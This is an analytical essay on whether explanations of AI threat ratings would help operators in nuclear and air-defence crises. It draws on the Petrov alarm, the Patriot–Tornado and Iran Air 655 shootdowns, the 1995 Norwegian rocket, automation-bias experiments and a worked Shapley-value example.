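The Soviet retaliation system Perimeter shows the limits of secrecy. As the journalist Nicholas Thompson described it in an NPR interview published by KPBS (2009), someone in the defence ministry would switch it on in a crisis. It would look for evidence of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory, then try to contact the ministry. If it found such evidence and got no answer, it would pass the ability to launch to a junior official in a bunker. The interviewer, Guy Raz, dates the system to 1984. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, which summarises Thompson's article in Wired, gives 1985 and says the system has been an open secret since 1993.

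George Shultz, the US secretary of state at the time, did not know about Perimeter, so it can't have deterred the American government, however well it worked.

Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, describes the system differently in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), as a set of rockets that relay launch orders if other lines of communication fail, with no automatic response. He writes that the Soviet Union never built the fully automatic version, but that a Central Committee official, Oleg Belyakov, complained in 1985 that a proposal for one was getting too little attention. Belyakov's memo specified that the automatic system should come "with a notification to the adversary", so at least one Soviet official recognised that the other side has to know about a deterrent.

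Thompson gives three reasons why Moscow kept Perimeter secret anyway. Soviet officials were secretive by habit, the Americans might have disabled or tricked a system they knew about, and Perimeter's main purpose was to restrain Soviet leaders. Leaders who could count on retaliation after their deaths didn't have to launch within ten minutes because of a radar signal that might be a flock of geese. So a secret system can still make a crisis safer by calming its owner. The United States, by contrast, kept a command post in the air around the clock and told the Soviets about it to deter them.

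For that purpose, Moscow needed to know that the United States could retaliate even if Washington was destroyed. It didn't need to know exactly when the crew would take over, and knowing the aircraft's position would mainly have helped an attacker. The defender of the island has similar choices. It can disclose that it will respond to intruders by intercepting them. It can also disclose the conditions for a response, such as an aircraft coming within 24 miles and not answering the radio. Or it can disclose the evidence behind a particular judgement, such as an aircraft's descent and base of departure on one night.

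Deterrence requires the opponent to know that a response will come. Advocates of clear red lines and advocates of vague ones disagree about how much the opponent should know about what would trigger it. Explanation methods mainly produce evidence about particular judgements. This evidence usually comes too late to deter the act in question, and it is the kind that helps an attacker most. Releasing it may still be worthwhile after a mistake, when the defender wants to show that it acted in good faith.

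So far, governments have been more willing to disclose who makes decisions than what their systems react to. In 2022 the United States pledged to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping issued a simpler statement to similar effect, but neither government gave the other a way to check that it was following its rule. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on nuclear policy in Biden's White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the way each country is actually integrating AI into its military is a well-kept secret.

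### Five questions of fact

People who think explanations matter little expect time pressure, standing rules and a rival's past conduct to decide most crises, whatever explanation the operator sees. They disagree with both the optimists and the critics about what happens in practice, and answering five questions would do much to settle who is right.

1. What did reasons do in past false alarms? Officers may have caught errors because they could see what a warning rested on, or for some unrelated reason, such as a second radar that showed nothing. In some cases, plausible reasons may have talked a crew into firing.
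2. Do explanations improve people's judgement? They help if users accept more of the correct ratings and reject more of the wrong ones. If users simply accept more of everything, the critics are right about overconfidence.
3. Are explanations faithful? An officer who checks the descent because the screen blames the descent is wasting her four minutes if the score came from something else.
4. Can an opponent believe an explanation? The defender has a motive to lie, and as with intelligence disclosures, the proof may be the thing it most wants to hide.
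5. Does opacity change how leaders behave in a crisis? They may become more cautious when they don't understand a rival's AI, as Schelling's argument suggests, or more inclined to assume the worst. If they behave much as they would have done anyway, explanations to the opponent matter less than either side believes.

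## What reasons did for operators in past false alarms and misidentifications

In 1983 Soviet software misidentified what was probably reflected sunlight as American missiles, and in 2003 an American air-defence system misidentified a British jet as an Iraqi missile. In 1988 an American cruiser's computers tracked an Iranian airliner correctly, but the cruiser's crew misreported the data and shot the airliner down. In 1995 Russian radar correctly measured a rocket that looked like an American missile but was carrying scientific instruments.

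None of these systems gave explanations of the kind researchers now develop. The operators had other reasons to go on, such as console figures, what colleagues told them and what they knew about the equipment. The records are detailed enough to judge, with some guesswork, whether a better explanation of the rating would have changed the outcome.

### Petrov and the Oko alarm, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow, where his job was to check warnings from Oko, the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The system reported one American missile launch, and eventually five. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, trace the alarm to a satellite that was in line with the sun and a missile field in Montana. Their best guess is that high clouds reflected enough sunlight into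 the satellite's infrared sensors to resemble a missile's exhaust.

*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Peace Magazine, 2000) reports that Petrov and his staff spent the first 15 seconds in shock, and that he had less than five minutes to make up his mind. He decided the alarm was false. The broadcaster RFE/RL gives three reasons: five missiles seemed too few for an American attack, he didn't entirely trust the new system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches.

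The number of missiles seems to have mattered most. Petrov's training had led him to expect an all-out assault, according to WGBH's *Stanislav Petrov, The Man Who Saved The World, Dies At 77* (2017), and he reasoned that nobody starts a war with just five missiles. He could work that out from the count on his screen and some knowledge of American strategy, without knowing what had gone wrong in the satellite. But the same reasoning would have led him to believe the alarm if the clouds had produced 500 false launches.

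Petrov's distrust of the system is the part of the story that best supports explainability. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he was deputy head of a department of combat algorithms and spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's software, which had gone into service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. He couldn't see why the system had reported these five launches, but he understood it better than an ordinary duty officer would have and knew how far to trust it.

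The radars probably contributed less than retellings suggest. Forden and colleagues write that radar gave Soviet leaders at most 15 minutes' warning and that the satellites were meant to extend this to about 30. So five minutes into the alarm, the radars would have shown nothing whether or not missiles were on their way, and the lack of a radar detection became informative only later. According to a Miami Herald article held by the National Security Archive, Petrov relaxed after about 23 minutes, when the missiles should already have hit.

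An explanation of Oko's alarm might not have helped Petrov. A faithful one might have been "bright infrared source over Montana, similar to a missile's exhaust", which would have made the alarm more convincing. A warning that the satellite was receiving reflected sunlight would have been much more useful, but the designers had chosen its viewing angle to keep sunlight out and did not expect this effect. The next year the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same missile fields from a different angle. Later officers could check an alarm against this second source without understanding the first.

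Most of what we know about Petrov's thinking comes from what he told journalists years later, and the accounts conflict. In the Miami Herald article, he chooses not to notify his superiors. In Peace Magazine, an alert has already gone to the general staff automatically, and Forden and colleagues infer from his account that staff officers were calling him for information. He also spoke of "a funny feeling in my gut", so the three grounds may partly be a later explanation of a hunch. The decision was not his alone, because command centres above his would also have assessed the alarm. After he overruled the machine, investigators examined his conduct, and he believed they wanted to blame him for faults in the hardware.

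### The Patriot battery and the Tornado, 2003

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait detected something descending towards it. The symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply, and fired. They destroyed an RAF Tornado returning to base and killed both airmen. The RAF's board of inquiry estimated that the crew had about one minute to decide (Ministry of Defence, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710*, 2004).

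The Patriot computer classified tracks by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to the query. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered those from all over the world, and the Tornado met them as it began its descent. The board thought the criteria should have been much narrower, based on what Iraq was known to have.

The Tornado's failure to reply was weaker evidence of a threat than it seemed. The battery could send an encrypted query but had not loaded the codes for a simpler one that all coalition aircraft in Iraq used. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit may have shown no warning of it. A power failure might have prevented replies to both queries, so loading the codes might not have saved the aircraft. The board nevertheless counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

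If the screen had explained the rating as "descending towards you, no reply to query", both reasons would have been true, and both would have encouraged the crew to fire. A fuller explanation might have added that friendly aircraft coming in to land can fit the same profile and that the battery had tried only one of two possible queries. This would have given the crew grounds for doubt, but they would have had little time to act on them. The US Army had also trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not concentrated on teaching them to spot false alarms.

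The board was more confident that extra time and outside information would have helped. It found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. A wider picture of the airspace would also have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. They lacked this picture because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they were reaching headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery.

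Explanations might have helped more if they had come months earlier. People had programmed the classification criteria, so an engineer could read them and could have seen that they were too broad for Iraq. The software was explainable in that sense, but nobody tightened the criteria before the war.

Even close allies with the same evidence described the accident differently. The British board listed eight contributory factors, most of them on the American side. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command stressed the Tornado's failed transponder and concluded that the Patriot crew had followed procedures.

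### Iran Air 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that the Iranian military also used. Seven minutes later the ship shot it down, killing the 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had recorded the whole flight. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (US Department of Defense, 1988), the report of Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry, compares the computer data with what the crew had reported.

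| | Recorded by the ship's systems | Reported by the crew |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | About 12,950 feet at missile launch, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Transponder | A civil code only | Also a military code used by Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Position | Inside its airway, 3.4 nautical miles from the centre line | Veering off its route into an attack position |

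Aegis did not classify the aircraft as a fighter. An operator first labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy" under a standing order for tracks coming out of Iran. Then the identification supervisor saw a military code and announced an F-14. Fogarty concluded that the code had probably come from a different aircraft on the ground, because the supervisor had left his equipment set to the range of the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on.

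The reports of a descent are harder to explain. When the aircraft was within about 15 miles, a petty officer began calling out that it was descending, although his own console should have shown it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested that stress had led him to unconsciously distort the data to fit the attack he expected, an effect they called "scenario fulfillment". The captain's air-warfare adviser passed the reports on without checking the altitude on the console in front of him. He told the inquiry he had realised that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he considered reliable.

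Captain Will Rogers learned of the aircraft about three minutes and 40 seconds before he decided to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats. He sensibly held his fire at 20 miles because the aircraft was not emitting the radar signals he expected from a fighter, and he had the ship keep challenging it by radio. When an officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge it, but nobody followed up on the suggestion.

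The US Department of Defense report lists 16 grounds for his decision. The claim that the aircraft was descending was false, and some of the true grounds were weak evidence. For example, the aircraft was flying straight at the ship, but by then the ship was only a mile from the centre line of a civil airway. An airliner on that route would also have closed on the ship, so the likelihood ratio for that item was not far above 1. An explanation that listed all 16 grounds would still have looked overwhelming.

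Senior officers disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. General George Crist, head of Central Command, wrote that the final report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted it. He argued that even without the F-14 identification, the aircraft would have remained "unidentified assumed hostile", and it was still approaching and not answering.

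If Crowe was right, the label from the standing order mattered more than any misread number. A screen that displayed "assumed enemy because it took off from Iran" would at least have reminded officers that the label was based on no evidence about this aircraft. If Fogarty and Crist were right, the information that could have saved the airliner was already on the consoles, and the crew needed a display that made them notice it. The large screens Rogers was using could not show altitude in real time. Crowe wanted the Navy to fix this weakness, and the Navy tried to address it in its later work on displays.

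The frigate USS Sides provides a partial comparison. Its captain watched the same aircraft from about 18 miles away, noted that it was at 11,000 feet and judged it no threat. His reasons included its course relative to his ship, the lack of radar emissions and past experience. But the aircraft was not heading for the Sides, and the Sides was not in the gun battle. His calmer judgement may have been due more to his situation than to better use of the data.

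The crew of the Vincennes also failed to make themselves understood to the aircraft. They addressed an "Iranian F-14" on a military emergency frequency and an unidentified aircraft on the civil one. An airline pilot who heard the civil calls would have had to work out from the course and speed that they were meant for him, and Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot probably wasn't listening.

The first public explanation was also wrong. Crowe said the plane had been travelling at more than 500 miles an hour, diving and outside its normal corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Fogarty found it had been slower, climbing and inside the corridor. Crowe's account matched what the crew believed, but Iranian controllers had just received a routine position report from the pilot, so they had good reason to think the Americans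 were lying.

### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews detected a rocket off the Norwegian coast. Norwegian and American scientists had launched it to study the northern lights, and it climbed to 1,453 kilometres, according to EUCOM, the US military command for Europe. The Russian officers couldn't identify it at once. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the rocket's altitude and distance travelled seemed to match those of a Trident II, an American submarine-launched missile.

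The radar measurements were accurate, and the rocket did resemble a Trident. An explanation that listed the height, the distance and the match with a Trident would have been faithful, but it would have made the wrong conclusion more convincing. Norway's foreign ministry had announced the launch in writing a month earlier, much as the defender of the island could explain its conduct in advance. The message never reached the radar crews, most likely because of a bureaucratic error, according to the Nuclear Museum.

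The alert reached Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase, but officials in Moscow soon recognised the mistake and stood down (Russia Matters, *This Week in History*, 2020). It's less clear what convinced them, but extra tracking time probably helped, because radar crews can better estimate where a rocket will land the longer they track it.

People who have studied the incident also disagree about how dangerous it was. In BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026), the military adviser Peter Pry describes Yeltsin opening his nuclear briefcase in earnest, when an immediate decision to launch was possible. Pavel Podvig rates the danger "three out of 10" and suggests that aides may have staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin the next day. Vladimir Dvorkin, a Russian nuclear expert, denies that there was any danger. If Podvig or Dvorkin is right, the warning system coped with an ambiguous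 rocket, and it would be a mistake to credit any single piece of information with preventing a war.

### The alarms that nobody remembers

These incidents are famous because they were deadly or frightening, which makes them a poor sample. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) gives some idea of how many routine cases are missing. In 1979 and 1980, American command centres held 1,500 to 2,000 conferences a year about possible missile launches, and they judged fewer than 100 a year to be potential threats to North America. Duty officers evidently dealt with nearly all of these without much trouble. The totals don't show what the officers looked at, or how often knowing the reason for an alarm helped them dismiss it.

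Podvig also reconstructs a less famous alarm in which the response went further. On 3 June 1980 a faulty 47-cent chip corrupted messages between command centres. A display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the American bomber force, showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200. Officers there also had data directly from satellites and radars, which showed no attack, but about two minutes after the first reading they ordered bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD gave the all-clear a minute later, but the alert lasted another half hour and an airborne command post took off. When the fault recurred on 6 June, bomber crews started their engines again, even though NORAD was already investigating the fault.

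The officers had access to the underlying evidence but still gave a lot of weight to a display that contradicted it. Podvig blames their checklists and the assumption behind them that the Soviet Union might attack at any minute. He thinks a checklist option along the lines of "I don't trust this thing" might have helped. As he points out, sending crews to their aircraft was arguably reversible, so the officers may have thought that a false alarm would do little harm.

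His reconstruction also includes an argument for explainability. In 1980 an officer who doubted the display could telephone NORAD, which received data from all the sensors and could check them. If the display had instead shown an AI system's assessment, and NORAD's staff hadn't known how the system produced it, the call might not have resolved the officer's doubt. Podvig himself suspects that the technology matters less than the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it.

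None of the systems in these incidents used machine learning, so the incidents can't show how officers would handle an error whose source nobody can find. After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, the British board could identify which of the system's criteria the aircraft had matched and recommend narrower ones. With a learned classifier, investigators would first have to discover what the criteria were.

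## Whether explanations help people judge a machine's warning

The Vincennes inquiry could establish what was on the ship's consoles, but not what the crew would have done with a better display. Experimenters can test that kind of question by giving similar people the same task, with and without explanations of the machine's warnings, and counting their mistakes. The main question is whether explanations help operators tell correct warnings from wrong ones or only make them more willing to accept both.

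Most of these experiments used civilians and harmless tasks, such as deciding whether a beer review was favourable. The US Navy ran one much closer to the island case.

### The Navy's list of evidence for and against

After Iran Air 655, the Navy began a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). *Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) Decision Support System* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes a prototype display that the programme's researchers built for a ship's captain and tactical action officer.

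In initial tests on existing equipment, experienced officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered climbing aircraft as descending, and kept their first assessment of an aircraft whatever they learned later. Other research had found that officers mostly assess a situation by matching it to something they have seen before. They tried to work out a story that would account for the data only about 12% of the time.

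Much of the display therefore consists of pictures. One panel plots an aircraft's altitude and distance over time, and an arrow elsewhere shows whether it is climbing or descending, which the crew of the Vincennes got wrong. The "Basis for Assessment" panel comes closest to an explanation in the modern sense. It lists the evidence for and against the current rating, what remains unknown, and what an officer must assume to accept the rating. For instance, rating an aircraft as a threat may require assuming that it is armed. A captain who sees this assumption could send a friendly aircraft to check.

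Eight expert Navy teams tried an early version in a simulator. Each team ran four peacekeeping scenarios with many ambiguous aircraft and little time, two with the prototype beside its usual displays and two with those displays alone. At the early and middle checks, but not the late one, teams using the prototype identified more of the contacts that a separate group of five experts considered critical. They were also more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats and spent less time asking one another for basic data.

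This result is encouraging, but it's hard to say how much the evidence list contributed, because the researchers lacked the resources to test each panel separately. Officers said the list helped substantially when the data conflicted and they had time to read it. They also rated it highly for avoiding attacks on friendly or neutral aircraft. However, they looked mostly at other panels and found the text-heavy ones harder to use. They disliked a panel that showed how closely an aircraft matched the profile of a known threat, and the designers dropped it. Performance scores depended mainly on noticing threats and acting on them, and no measure counted harmless aircraft that a crew wrongly attacked.

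Later Navy research gives reason to doubt that listing contrary evidence is enough. *Air Threat Assessment*, by Liebhaber and Feher, summarises studies from around 2000 in which officers with air-defence experience rated aircraft. The officers gave most weight to six cues, starting with where the aircraft had come from and its transponder code. They formed an idea of what kind of aircraft they were rating and checked the cues against it. When a cue didn't fit, the researchers saw no sign that officers switched to a different idea. Instead, the officers fitted the cue into their existing idea, and in about 36% of cases they offered an explanation for it. An officer who believes the aircraft off the island is attacking could read "began on a civil air route" in the contrary column and conclude that the crew is using the route as cover.

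Officers also told the researchers that they distrusted numerical threat ratings, which suggest more precision than such a judgement can have. They preferred "high", "medium" and "low". They would probably have objected to a rating of 0.87, but "high" would be just as misleading if most high ratings were false.

### Explanations that make people agree more

By 2020 several civilian studies had reported that people decide better when an AI explains its recommendations. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was considerably more accurate than the people it advised. In one study on spotting fake reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people working with the AI about 75%. Even a worthless explanation would have raised people's scores if it made them agree with the AI more often.

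Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged beer reviews or book reviews, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. Participants who worked with the AI saw its recommendation and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation. For the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that counted most towards the recommendation, and for the logic questions it was a written justification.

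People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but explanations did not significantly improve results over showing the confidence figure. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

In peacetime air defence, the gains and losses from accepting more warnings would not cancel out. In the invented figures used earlier, the system correctly rates 99 aircraft as hostile and wrongly rates 999 as hostile. If explanations make officers ten percentage points more likely to accept any hostile rating, they will act on about 10 more real attacks and about 100 more harmless flights. A missed attack may be so much worse than a needless interception that a government would accept the extra interceptions. But it could get the same result more cheaply by ordering officers to launch interceptors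 more readily.

A pilot study tested something like the Navy's two columns. Crowdworkers, 50 in each group, judged 50 beer reviews. One group saw highlights only for the verdict the AI recommended, and another also saw highlights for the opposite verdict. The second group was less inclined to follow wrong advice, perhaps because the extra highlights kept readers from stopping at a positive first sentence and missing a complaint at the end. However, the first group did better overall. The main experiment also tested showing the other side only when the AI was unsure, but this did not significantly improve accuracy either.

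### When checking is cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest a reason for such disappointing results in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. They think people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit of catching a mistake, and that many experiments used explanations that didn't make checking any easier. For example, an AI might estimate the calories in a photographed meal and justify its total by listing the calories in each ingredient. Checking the list takes about as much work as making one's own estimate, so many people will accept the total.

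The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. On harder mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers with explanations, because following an explanation was much easier than solving the maze unaided. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the researchers made the explanations easier to use, and when they paid more for correct answers.

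If the operator on the island has a second radar, she can easily check whether the object is "descending steeply". "Resembles earlier attack runs" is harder to check, because she would have to find the earlier runs and compare them in four minutes. A crisis gives her a much stronger incentive to get the answer right than any bonus in an experiment, but it also makes each minute of checking riskier.

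A more basic difference is that checking a route through a maze settles whether it reaches the exit, while confirming that the aircraft is descending doesn't tell the operator whether the crew means to attack. An easy check is most useful when its result would differ between an attacker and a harmless flight.

Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which such measures led people to accept both wrong and correct advice less often. An air-defence operator would also lose time.

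### What pooled experiments show

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

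That null result is weaker evidence against explanations than it seems. It concerns overall performance, so it would look the same if explanations did nothing or if they helped when the advice was correct and hurt when it was wrong, as in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. The analysis also compares experiments that differed in many other ways.

People's own skill mattered more than explanations did. People working with the AI tended to do better than either alone when they were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when they were not as good as it. One team ran the same experiment on different tasks with an AI that was right 73% of the time. On bird photographs, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was less than if they had always followed it. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people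 who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. If so, an officer who reads radar tracks well may gain more from a rating without an explanation than a less skilled officer gains from a rating with one.

A newer analysis is more favourable to explanations. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, which includes language models. Across 420 papers, people with AI again did better than people alone, and this time the gain was larger when the AI gave an explanation. Perhaps explanations from language models are easier to follow than highlighted words, but the analysis can't show that explanations caused the larger gain. The AI also tended to help most on tasks where it was better than people, and on those tasks an explanation can raise scores simply by making people agree with the AI more often.

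Among the 171 results that included the AI's performance alone, people working with AI still did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone. The analysis leaves out simple classifiers, so it applies more to an analyst who questions a language model about a rival's plans than to an operator looking at a radar score. Humans checked the AI agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage.

### Identifying aircraft on unexplained advice

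The best-known experiment with a military task tested how far people rely on advice, but did not test explanations. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify aircraft as their own forces' or an enemy's. Each person saw ten aircraft, for ten or seven seconds each, and judged them by features such as the shape of the tail. In most rounds an adviser then gave its own identification, and the participant could keep or change their answer.

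The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether they described it as extensively tested or still in testing, and whether its advice was right. They also varied the time limit and how much of the aircraft was visible. In every condition, the adviser identified the aircraft without giving reasons.

People with a moderate background in AI relied on AI advice most. The estimated chance that a participant would change an answer after receiving it was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. People who had done well in practice rounds generally changed their answers less. Participants changed their answers more when the researchers said the adviser was well tested. They also changed them more in the harder rounds, where one of the identifying features could be completely hidden and they had less to check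 the advice against.

The description of testing is the closest thing to an explanation in the experiment. It covers the system as a whole, like the record of past errors that a head of government would want to hear about. People responded to it, though they can't tell from an adviser's test record which of its identifications are wrong.

In May 2025 researchers ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) compared the cadets with the 702 civilians in the original sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They estimate that in the easier rounds where participants could see enough of the aircraft to know the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice 8% of the time and civilians 18%.

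The cadets also paid more attention than the civilians to the adviser's test record. They changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was well tested and in 4.6% when it was still in testing. The civilians largely ignored the difference, changing their answers in 11.7% and 11.4% of rounds.

Kahn and colleagues think military education and training with AI may explain the cadets' better results, but they don't claim to have proved it. The civilians took part in 2022, when far fewer people had used AI tools. The cadets also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, against 52% for the civilians. The estimates of 8% and 18% adjust for that difference in practice scores, but cadets may differ from other students in ways the researchers didn't measure.

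It's less clear how well the cadets used correct advice. The paper reports that both groups rejected it in about 45% of trials, but this figure seems to include trials in which cadets kept their answer because they already agreed with the adviser.

### Conditions under which explanations help

The idea that explanations help by making a warning easier to check has the best experimental support. This benefit depends on operators having time to check, and the Navy officers said much the same about their evidence list. An operator with four minutes can perhaps follow up one or two reasons, so the display should start with those that are quickest to check and most likely to distinguish an attack from a harmless flight.

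She also needs independent evidence to check them against, not a second screen fed by the same radar. Participants in the aircraft experiments could look at the picture themselves, and they relied on the adviser more when part of it was missing. But independent evidence isn't always enough, since the officers who had bomber crews start their engines in June 1980 also had independent evidence.

Training probably matters, although the experiments don't isolate its effect. The results from the cadets and the bird photographs suggest that people who know the task, or know something about AI, are harder to mislead. According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, the most effective designs make users engage critically with the AI's output and verify it independently. Explanations that are simplistic or hard to follow can increase misplaced trust, especially among people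 who know little about AI. In *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, Johnston, Paris and Smith set out a plan to study the Navy's display and training together. That seems the right approach, since a crew trained to trust the system and fire early, as the Patriot crews were, may disregard a column listing reasons for doubt.

There is little direct evidence that showing contrary evidence beside supporting evidence remedies one-sided explanations. In the beer-review pilot, this seemed to reduce over-reliance but did not improve overall accuracy. The Navy's list was only one panel in a larger display, and officers in later research tended to explain away contrary evidence. A false-alarm rate on the same screen may be harder to explain away than a single cue.

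### From the laboratory to a crisis lasting minutes

The direction of these results probably applies to real systems better than the numbers do. In the aircraft experiments the advice was wrong about half the time. Real systems are right far more often, which can make their errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people follow wrong advice more often when a system has been consistently accurate than when its accuracy has varied. The island's invented classifier is right about 99% of flights, so an operator may come to trust it even though most of its hostile ratings are false. Or she may see so many false hostile ratings that she ignores a correct one. It's hard to predict which will happen, but 8% is not a safe estimate of how often a trained officer would accept a false warning.

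The cadets also worked alone, on one aircraft at a time, for a small amount of course credit. The captain of the Vincennes was fighting gunboats when his own crew wrongly told him the aircraft was descending. Among these experiments, only the Navy's trial put expert crews under anything close to that workload, and it predates modern machine learning by many years. No experiment tested military operators with explanations from a learned classifier, a few minutes to decide and a realistic share of false alarms all together.

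A real crisis can be easier than a laboratory task in one respect. Participants could only keep or change their answer, but an officer can call on another frequency, ask headquarters, or send up fighters with orders to look and not to fire. If the pilots get close enough to see a row of passenger windows, the operator no longer needs the classifier's reasons. However, the opponent will have seen the fighters take off before the pilots can identify the aircraft.

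## Whether explanations report what the system did

Mohan describes an image classifier that seemed to recognise horses but was responding to watermarks and copyright tags shared by the horse photographs. If someone had added a language model to give reasons for each label, its output might have included the hooves and the tail. A person checking those reasons would have found both in the picture and trusted the classifier more.

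A threat classifier could fail in the same way if all the recordings of real attacks used to train it came from one radar site and it learned to associate that site's electronic noise with hostility. If the screen showed a steep descent as the reason for the classification, the operator could confirm the descent on a second radar and still not discover that the classifier had relied on the noise.

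### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

Some models are simple enough to need no separate explanation. A points system might add two points for high speed, three for a silent transponder and four for leaving a civil airway, and rate an aircraft hostile at seven or more. An officer can redo the sum by hand, and the explanation is faithful because it is the model. Mohan reports the usual objection that simple models perform worse than complex ones, but adds that better performance doesn't guarantee accurate or unbiased decisions, since a complex model's flaws are harder to find. The objection is strong for drone video, where a classifier works from huge numbers of pixels, but it may be much weaker for radar tracks, which a dozen or so numbers can summarise. An air force could check this by testing both kinds of model on the same recorded flights.

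If a model is too complex to read, developers can add an explanation afterwards. A popular kind scores each input by how much it affected the output. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes one such method, LIME, which fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour around the case in question and uses the simple model's weights as the scores. These scores reflect what the complex model did only as far as the simple model matches it.

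A counterfactual, such as "harmless if the transponder had answered", is easier to verify because anyone with access to the model can change that input and run the model again. But many other changes may also have reversed the rating, and an officer who sees only one of them doesn't learn what else the rating depended on.

Other systems explain a rating by retrieving similar past cases. A line like "46 of the 50 most similar flights were harmless" would give an officer a rough false-alarm rate, which the other kinds of explanation don't provide. But somebody has to decide what counts as similar, and the retrieved flights may not be the ones that shaped the rating. If the archive consists mostly of attacks, nearly every new aircraft will resemble an attacker.

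A language model can also write out its reasoning in ordinary sentences. This is the easiest kind of explanation to read, and most recent research on faithfulness is about it.

### Two inputs and a score of 0.85

Many input scores are Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which uses this idea to give each input an importance value for a single prediction.

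Suppose a classifier uses only two inputs, high speed and a silent transponder. It gives a score of 0.05 if neither is present, 0.25 for speed alone, 0.35 for a silent transponder alone and 0.85 for both. The two inputs together raise the score by 0.80. Each input's share of that increase depends on which is added first, so the method averages over both orders.

| Order | Added by speed | Added by silent transponder |
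|---|---|---|
| Speed, then transponder | 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.20 | 0.85 − 0.25 = 0.60 |
| Transponder, then speed | 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.50 | 0.35 − 0.05 = 0.30 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.35 | 0.45 |

For a model with p inputs, the credit for input j is the sum, over every group T of the other inputs, of

[|T|! × (p − |T| − 1)! / p!] × (score with T and j − score with T)

where |T| is the number of inputs in the group. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the inputs in T come before j, and with two inputs it is always one half. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists four properties that no other way of scoring inputs satisfies together. One is that the credits add up to the whole change, as 0.35 and 0.45 add up to 0.80 here.

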